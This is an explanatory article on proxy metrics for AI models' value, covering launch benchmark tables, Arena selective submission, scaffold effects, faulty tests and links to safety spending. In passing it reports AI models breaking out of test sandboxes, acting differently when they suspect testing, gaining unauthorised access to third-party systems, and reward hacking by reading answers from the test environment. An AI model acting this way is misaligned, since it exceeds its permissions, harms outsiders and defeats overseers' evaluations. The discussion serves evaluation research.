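# Proxy metrics for the value of AI models and their effect on safety investment

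## What are proxy metrics, and who uses them to make decisions?

A proxy metric is a figure that people use in place of something that matters to them but is hard to measure directly. The value of an artificial intelligence (AI) model depends on how much good it does, for whom, and at what risk to everyone else. Nobody can observe that directly, so developers, investors, foundations, governments and customers use figures such as test scores, user counts, revenue and safety test results. Critics argue that some of these figures are misleading and can lead developers to spend less on preventing harm. Whether they are right depends on what each figure measures and who acts on it.

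### One release and its figures

On 9 November 2026 the US developer Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, with strict safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives results on fourteen tests, most of them beside rival models' results.

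More figures followed within two weeks. The model took first place on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported its ranking on Arena, where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) brought Anthropic's safety results to a wider public.

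| Figure | Result for the new model | Comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | 32.4% for Fable 5.1; 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 65 | First, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | PYMNTS |
| Arena votes, overall | 1503 | Seventh; Fable 5.1 also has 1503 | IT之家 |
| Arena votes, front-end web development | 1824 | First | IT之家 |
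| Requests blocked by Fable's safeguards | About 55% fewer | Against Fable 5.1 | Help Net Security |
| Test scenarios in which Mythos broke out of its sandbox | 3.1% | 21% for Mythos 5.1 | Help Net Security |

The coding score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A launch metric is a figure that a developer publishes when it releases a model, and most are benchmark scores or rankings. The developer chooses which figures to publish, and the comparisons are not always like for like. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 and reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* pointed out that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

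A software company deciding whether to buy Fable 5.2 has some reason to do so in a coding score that rose almost 17 points in one version. The overall Arena votes give it less reason to upgrade, since Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 have the same rating. Both results may be sound, because voters express a preference and many may not bring tasks hard enough to separate the two models. Even one benchmark can rank models differently depending on how it is scored. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 when graders follow a rubric (66.1% against 61.2%) but loses to it on an Elo rating, which ranks models by head-to-head comparison (1785 against 1800). Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, and IT之家 lists it at half the price of Fable 5.2.

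Investors care about sales, which test scores affect only if customers act on them. Usage figures are a more direct sign of a model's value. They count users, customers, revenue or tokens (the units of text by which developers bill). The software company Vercel publishes such figures from its gateway, which passes customers' requests to models from many suppliers. Opus 5.5 drew just over 14% of spending on the gateway in October, its first full month, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. Vercel also found that a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. These figures suggest that a lead at launch brings a few weeks of high usage, at least among customers who can switch models as easily as Vercel's can.

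A safety team would probably look first at the sandbox result. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computing environment meant to be sealed off), and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside in about one scenario in thirty, down from one in five for its predecessor. But it also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reported how often awareness of a test shaped the model's choices (43% of audit transcripts, by one internal measure) but almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

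The 55% drop in blocked requests is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, and if so, users have benefited at nobody's expense. But if some of the requests that now get through are dangerous, the drop reflects a loss of safety.

### Four meanings of a model's value

People who argue about what a model is worth may mean any of four things. Performance on tasks is how well the model does defined pieces of work, which benchmarks are meant to measure. Benefit to users is what customers gain over their next best option, after subtracting the price and the time they spend checking the output. Revenue to the developer is what customers pay. Net benefit to society is everyone's gains minus the costs and harms, including harms to people who never used the model.

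These can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a firm pays $40, the price of a million output tokens from Fable 5.2, for code that saves it $100 of programmers' time. The firm is $60 better off. If the computing costs Anthropic $25, Anthropic keeps $15, and the two together gain $75. Now suppose the code has a security flaw, and thieves use it to steal data, which costs the firm's customers $200. Society is then $125 worse off overall. The flaw doesn't change the model's benchmark score, the firm's immediate saving or Anthropic's $40 of revenue.

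Revenue is an unreliable indicator even of the developer's own financial position. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made enormous losses in the same period, according to the business newsletter *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

### Why safety is harder to observe than capability

A customer usually finds out quickly whether a model can do a job, for example by running the code it writes. Some flaws take longer to appear, as when code that works today proves impossible to maintain next year. Users also notice some safety problems immediately, such as a model refusing a harmless request. But serious harms tend to be rare and slow to appear, and they often affect people other than the buyer.

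Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case with all of these features. Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems four times, each during cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as severe.

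Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model causes some harm with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no instance in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A developer that ran 1,800 scenarios and saw no failures could therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 600. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks would have about a 98% chance of showing no failures in that test, but would fail about 100 times over ten million tasks in real use. The calculation also assumes that the test scenarios resemble real use, which is optimistic.

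Delay matters because by the time a harm comes to light, many buyers have moved on to a successor with new launch metrics. The January incident took about seven months to surface, while Vercel's customers lose interest in a typical model within weeks. When the harm falls on outsiders, the buyer also has little reason to look for it or pay to prevent it, a problem economists model as an externality.

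Proxy metrics affect how outsiders see safety investment, which is the money, staff or computing power that an organisation uses, or the delay it accepts, to reduce harm from AI systems. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts used computing power and staff time. It mostly showed that there were no more cases of the same kind to find, a result that the tables published at model launches don't include.

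### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

A metric can be a poor proxy from the start, or it can become one after people start optimizing for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, someone may pass a multiple-choice medical exam and still be unable to examine a frightened patient, so passing is evidence of medical knowledge but only weak evidence of skill as a doctor. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) applies the same example to AI models that score well on medical questions. The study it describes, by 42 researchers, reviewed 445 benchmarks. Around half were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but did not define them clearly, and only 16% of the reviewed studies used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods,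 readers cannot tell whether a small lead is real or due to chance.

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its link with what it stood for once people optimise it. In England, the share of pupils who reached grade C in the GCSE exams, which most pupils take at 16, became a common measure of schools. Schools responded by concentrating on pupils at the border between D and C, which can raise a school's figure without teaching its strongest or weakest pupils anything more.

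Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, who wrote in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is stronger because it drops Goodhart's "tend". Goodhart's weaker claim is easier to defend, because a measure can stay reliable under a good deal of pressure if nobody knows an easier way to raise it than doing the work it stands for.

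### Who decides, and what they can see

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes who takes part in AI evaluation and what each party can observe. The paper uses this description to build a simulation and offers the results as hypotheses to test, but the description is useful without the simulation. It includes independent evaluators and the press, which mainly produce and report figures. Five other groups make the decisions that most affect safety spending.

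| Who | What they decide | Figures they can see | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | What to train, when to release, how much to spend on safety | Public scores, their own user data and sales, internal safety tests | Rivals' internal tests; harms that leave no trace in their records |
| Customers | Which model to buy and when to switch | Leaderboards, prices, news coverage, their own experience | Rare failures; harms to other people |
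| Investors | Which companies to fund, and at what price | Benchmark scores, adoption, revenue, news of incidents | Most internal safety results |
| Foundations | Which research and testing groups to support | Published scores and papers, incident reports, grantees' results | Most internal safety results |
| Governments | Which tests, disclosures and limits to require | Public leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports | Models' true capabilities; how satisfied users are |

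Dave and colleagues compare AI models to what economists call credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot fully judge even after using them, so customers rely on published scores. Governments depend on published figures because they see little of what goes on inside a developer, and some have written tests into law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols, and it refers to "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as the Oxford Internet Institute notes. This means a weak benchmark can become part of a legal duty.

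Even AI developers, who know the most about their models, use judgment as well as metrics to make decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes how Anthropic applies its risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which it promises stronger protections: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." In one biology exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have changed its decision. He disputes a separate decision on autonomy, and cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

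### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on the subject often show that a metric is flawed and then conclude that it changed what people spent on safety. That conclusion also requires evidence that people rely on the metric and that this reliance changed their spending.

Researchers can show that a proxy metric is flawed by comparing it with what it stands for or by examining how its makers built it. The review of 445 benchmarks is an example, but it does not show whether any particular investor or safety team acted on any of those benchmarks.

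To establish that someone relied on a proxy metric, the evidence has to show that they would have bought, funded or released something different if the figure had been different. Timing alone is not enough. Anthropic's shares closed up 17% on their first day of trading, less than two weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2, according to Rike and Buchanan. Investors that day knew the model's scores, but they also knew about the company's sales and its rivals, so the price rise doesn't show how much the scores mattered. Reliance can also be psychological. The management researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler named this surrogation, as when a manager whose job is to raise customer satisfaction comes to treat the survey score as the satisfaction itself.

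An effect on safety spending is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody observes what the organisation would have spent otherwise. The direction of the effect is also unclear. A company might cut its testing after a reassuring safety score or hire after an embarrassing one. High capability scores can also increase spending. Anthropic says it put safeguards on Fable 5.2 because of the model's advanced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, even though the safeguards send some paying customers' requests to weaker models.

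## How are the benchmark scores announced at a launch chosen and produced?

The developer of a model chooses which benchmark scores to report in the launch announcement and how to run the tests. Either choice can make the same model look better or worse.

### Which benchmarks developers announce

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) is the most thorough count of the benchmarks developers report at launch. The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark they found in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They chose the developers by their performance on Arena and their place among the notable models in Stanford University's AI Index. Seven are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Of the 139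 releases, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark. The dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, lists 231 benchmarks, counting minor variants of the same test as one.

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 of those (38.5% of the total) appeared in a single release. The other 57 appeared more than once in the same developer's announcements, so a customer could use them to follow that developer's progress but not to compare it with a rival's. Even the most popular benchmark, the US school mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in just 46.8% of releases. Some of this fragmentation is to be expected, because the dataset includes models that generate images, audio or video, and a mathematics test would be irrelevant to them.

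Developers label the same benchmark differently, and differences between their models don't explain why. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of release announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have put it under reasoning, xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has put it under "text". A customer who compares one developer's coding scores with another's reasoning scores may therefore be comparing results from the same test.

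Industry also writes more of the tests than it used to. Across the dataset, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers wrote or helped write 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. A developer's test can be good, and may be closer to customers' work than an academic exam. But the developer knows its contents while training the model, and outsiders may not be able to run it.

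Developers kept reporting scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, after errors in it were published. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. More than 60% of the test's mentions in the dataset came after that, and Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. They may be right, but the test was new in 2025 and still gaining users, so most of the mentions would probably have come late in the year anyway. Chemistry and biology make up only about 18% of the questions. If FutureHouse's rate holds for all of them, roughly 5% of the test's answers are doubtful, which is enough to make a lead of two or three points meaningless but not a lead of thirty. OpenAI's September 2026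 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, still includes a score on the test.

The study covers only one year, so it cannot show long-term trends. A single author assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the others reviewed the choices. The study also treats SWE-bench Verified, a coding test from August 2024, as a 2025 benchmark, which slightly distorts its figures for new tests. Its most important limit is that it leaves out model cards, the technical documents in which developers usually report safety results. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias, harm or safety in any of the announcements, but this is evidence of what developers advertised, not of what they tested. The finding also does not hold for every launch since. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has a table of six results on alignment, meaning how far the model acts as its developer and users intend.

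### Settings that move a score

After picking a test, a developer still has to choose the wording of the prompt, how the model produces its answers, the software around the model and the computer service that runs it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, goes through these choices one at a time in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

The prompt now matters less than people might expect, at least on simple tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and the four common programs for running it use differently worded instructions and different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Epoch AI varied both for one of OpenAI's open models and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a score near 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or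 about 3 percentage points, so a single run has a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. Epoch AI saw a similar spread when it repeated the test with the same implementation.

The number of attempts matters more. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Both figures are correct, but only the first applies to a customer who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

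When a test has a model work through a task by itself, the part of the test's set-up that most affects the score is the scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. By comparison, all six models in OpenAI's launch table are within 7 points of one another on the coding test DeepSWE. An evaluator can run every model on the same plain scaffold, which makes the comparison fairer but may lower the scores of models built to work with other tools. Giving each model the best scaffold available shows what the model can do, but makes it hard to tell whether a result is due to the model or the software.

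The choice of provider affects open models most, because anyone can host them and some companies do it badly. Epoch AI ran Z.ai's GLM-4.6 through 15 hosting services. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the model scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond at the best service and below 40% at the worst. Some services cut answers short or returned nothing. The gap overstates the problem for published scores, because Epoch AI counted persistent service errors as wrong answers here but normally resolves them before reporting a result. But new models fared worse than established ones, so independent scores from the first days after a launch may be too low.

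Even the list of tasks can differ between testers. OpenAI tested two of its 2025 models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because it had trouble with the computing environment for the rest. Epoch AI uses 484.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra with two scaffolds and several levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model computes before it acts. The results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

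| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

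The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarised long conversations. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. Changing the computing budget changed Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter harness, so the effect of one setting can depend heavily on another.

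OpenAI had argued for the more generous scaffold two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official scaffold at the time discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI changed both settings, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while producing a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that the higher score is closer to what customers get because ChatGPT and its coding product already work this way. ARC Prize keeps its shared, minimal interface so that it can compare developers' models under the same conditions. It treats a model's performance with its own developer's features as a separate question, and now publishes both scores. Astra's 99.9% is the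 more relevant score for customers who want to know what it can do inside OpenAI's products, while its 62.7% is more useful for choosing between Astra and a rival.

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and named the scaffold only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score, unlike Astra's, came from the standard scaffold, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without saying so. With both models on the standard scaffold, the improvement was 55 points, which is still very large but much less than the 92 points the launch table implied.

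### Selective submission to Arena

Arena looks harder to manipulate, because the public writes new questions every day. Arena turns votes into ratings using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, it should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. With a 100-point lead, it should win about 64% of them, and with an 11-point lead, just under 52%.

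Developers can also test models on Arena before releasing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used records of about two million contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions at once and made public only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 versions on Arena in March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4. Google had 10 in the first quarter of the year, and academic laboratories had none.

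Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because each rating contains some luck. If a developer submits equally good versions and their ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard error of σ, the highest rating will on average be too high by about 0.56σ for two versions, 1.54σ for ten and 2.25σ for fifty. The size of this inflation in points depends on σ. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena, which runs Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that they simply picked the spread that produced the 100 points. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

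The evidence favors LMArena on how much luck can raise a score. Picking the best of ten equally good versions would add 100 points only if the standard error were about 65 points. When Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a small model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error nearer 10. Luck alone therefore seems to add 10 or 20 points. That can still matter where ratings are close together, and four other models scored between the two copies.

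But developers don't usually submit identical copies. In a further trial, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena replies that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair answer if the version voters like best is also the most useful, and if customers receive that version.

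In its launch post for Llama 4, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta claimed an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Llama 4 Maverick model. The version people could download was different. LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked below several older rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

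In Meta's defence, it had labelled the model as experimental, and Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer about the customisation. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

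A developer can also train on the data it collects from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the data Arena generated. When the researchers trained a small model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks barely improved. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as the judge. The experiment shows that a developer could train specifically for Arena, but it doesn't show that any did.

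Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product, so both sides have an interest in the dispute. LMArena (2025) has since started marking a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, which removes most of the effect of luck. It still lets developers test several versions privately and keeps the ratings of withdrawn versions private, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish them all. Willison complained about this in 2025, arguing that outsiders could learn a lot from the hidden scores about how well developers were doing.

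### Defects in the tests

A developer can run a test honestly and still get a misleading score if the test is faulty. In each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a real problem in open-source software, and automatic checks test whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test) had checks that rejected correct solutions. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models had trouble with.

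Faulty checks cast doubt on high scores as well as low ones. An Anthropic model has scored 93.9% on the test, which leaves only about 30 failures. The model must therefore have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty tasks, either because its solutions happened to match what the checks required or because it had seen the answers in training. Readers can't tell which from the score alone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

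Many evaluators have moved to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, adopted it for its public dashboard and runs every model on the same scaffold, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI examined the defects of this test too, in a July 2026 audit.

Models sometimes score well on a benchmark without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, appeared to beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench until a developer noticed that the test environment still contained the official fixes and that the model had been reading them. The result had already attracted a lot of attention by then, The Decoder reports. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that such weaknesses are widespread,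 with agents able to score highly on eight benchmarks without solving the tasks. This doesn't show that developers' published scores were produced this way. Checking that requires reading the records of what a model did, which few launch announcements include.

Scores can also be inflated if a model has seen the test material before. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the models might have come across those flaws before, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so prior exposure may account for only part of the drop. Although both scores fell sharply, the ranking of the two models stayed the same.

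### What a reader can infer from a launch table

There is still a good case for using launch scores. They are available on the first day, when many customers are deciding whether to switch, while a proper workplace trial can take months. They are also cheap to produce by industry standards. Astra's run of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, cost about $19,000. Developers also seem to report simple tests accurately, since Epoch AI found that their scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. Readers can reduce the effect of a fault in any one test by combining many, as Epoch AI does in an index that draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models.

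OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows, 38 of which give scores for both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is ahead in all 38. OpenAI chose the rows and reports each model's best score at any level of effort, but choosing the rows would hardly be enough to put Astra ahead in all 38 if it were no better than Sol, especially as outsiders wrote many of the tests. A customer who already uses Sol can therefore be fairly confident that Astra is more capable, but it is harder to tell how much more useful Astra would be in that customer's work.

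Comparisons with rivals are weaker, because only 17 of the 40 rows include a score for Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model. Astra leads in 15 of those. The 23 blanks don't support any conclusion, since some are for OpenAI's internal tests and others may mean only that nobody had run Fable 5.1 on that test. To OpenAI's credit, it published two results that favour its rival, on Humanity's Last Exam (65.0% against 57.2%) and on the Artificial Analysis index.

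The coding rows show why the figures deserve more attention than the claims above them. OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but at least one Claude model scores higher in three of its six coding rows. The margins are under half a point on both versions of FrontierCode, where, according to a footnote, Astra had extra instructions about writing clean code. OpenAI says it didn't tune them for the test, but readers can't tell how many points they added. These rows don't justify calling Astra either the best or worse than Claude. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 12 points, which is enough to take seriously if both models ran under similar conditions.

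GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading models. The six in the table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a range of about seven questions out of 198. At scores that high, the margin of error on a single run is about three points either way, so another run might well rank the models in a different order.

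## How well do benchmark scores predict useful work?

A benchmark score predicts useful work if the test's tasks resemble the work and its scoring rewards what a customer would pay for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier, found that academic benchmarks often fall short on both counts.

The researchers started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. The questions covered what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded.

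Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-English request. About 41% used invented tasks at least in part, such as answering questions about what each speaker in a fictional conversation believes. Most (81%) relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as the stored one. This works for arithmetic but not for a legal memo. Only 31% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. That is probably the most important figure for anyone buying a model, because the other articles give little direct evidence that a high score predicts performance outside the test.

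A well-designed exam can still be unrepresentative of useful work. The mathematics competition AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well the model will handle the awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark designers. Designers should define what they are measuring, keep other skills (such as following a strict answer format) from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole field. They should explain the limits of any material they reuse, check whether it was in models' training data, and report statistical uncertainty. They should also study the mistakes models make and justify the test's relevance to real applications. Bean and colleagues apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.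 They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it as evidence of general logical reasoning.

The review's percentages are approximate. Two experts read each article in a sample of 46, and their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies published without peer review, including many in launch tables.

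### Why ten points have no fixed value

A benchmark score usually weights every task equally, whatever the task is worth, so a model can gain ten points on tasks that nobody pays for without becoming more useful. The value of a ten-point gain also depends on the starting score. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model gets each step right independently with probability *p*, and nobody corrects its mistakes. The model then finishes the job correctly with probability *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 50% to 60% lifts that probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is still too low to be useful. Raising *p* from 80% to 90% lifts it from 11% to 35%, and raising *p* from 89% to 99% lifts it from 31% to 90%. In practice people do correct mistakes, so real jobs are more forgiving, but the value of a ten-point gain can still range from almost nothing to a great deal.

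Some newer tests use tasks with a known price or human working time, which should make their scores easier to interpret. Brand and Burnham compared three of these tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026).

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor | CAIS and Scale AI |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
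| Type of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who judges the result | Human experts | An AI model with a rubric | Human experts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

All three benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work, yet their top scores in the same month ranged from 4% to 74%. None of these scores alone shows what share of office work AI can do.

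### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each sector, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Another expert in the same occupation compares the model's result with a professional's, without being told which is which. The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties.

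Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, in 2025, with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

This doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 Pro could do 74% of these people's jobs, because each task comes with everything the model needs, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants and which files matter. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. Experts also disagree about quality, with two human graders agreeing 71% of the time. Presentation affects their judgments too. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work and layout more carefully, its win rate rose by about five points. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are, and one badly wrong insurance report may cost more than several good ones save.

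OpenAI's estimate of time savings deals with part of this problem. It assumes that an expert tries the model, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. With a single attempt, the expected time is

*m* + *r* + (1 − *w*)*h*

where *m* is the time spent getting an answer, *r* is the time spent reviewing it, *w* is the chance that it is good enough, and *h* is the time the task takes by hand. The model saves time only if *m* + *r* is less than *wh*. For a seven-hour task and a *w* of 47.6%, the expert breaks even at about 3.3 hours of prompting and reviewing. Graders took a little over an hour per comparison, so there is room for a large saving. But the formula assumes that reviewers catch every bad answer, and it treats a result that matches a professional's as the only acceptable kind.

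### METR's time horizon

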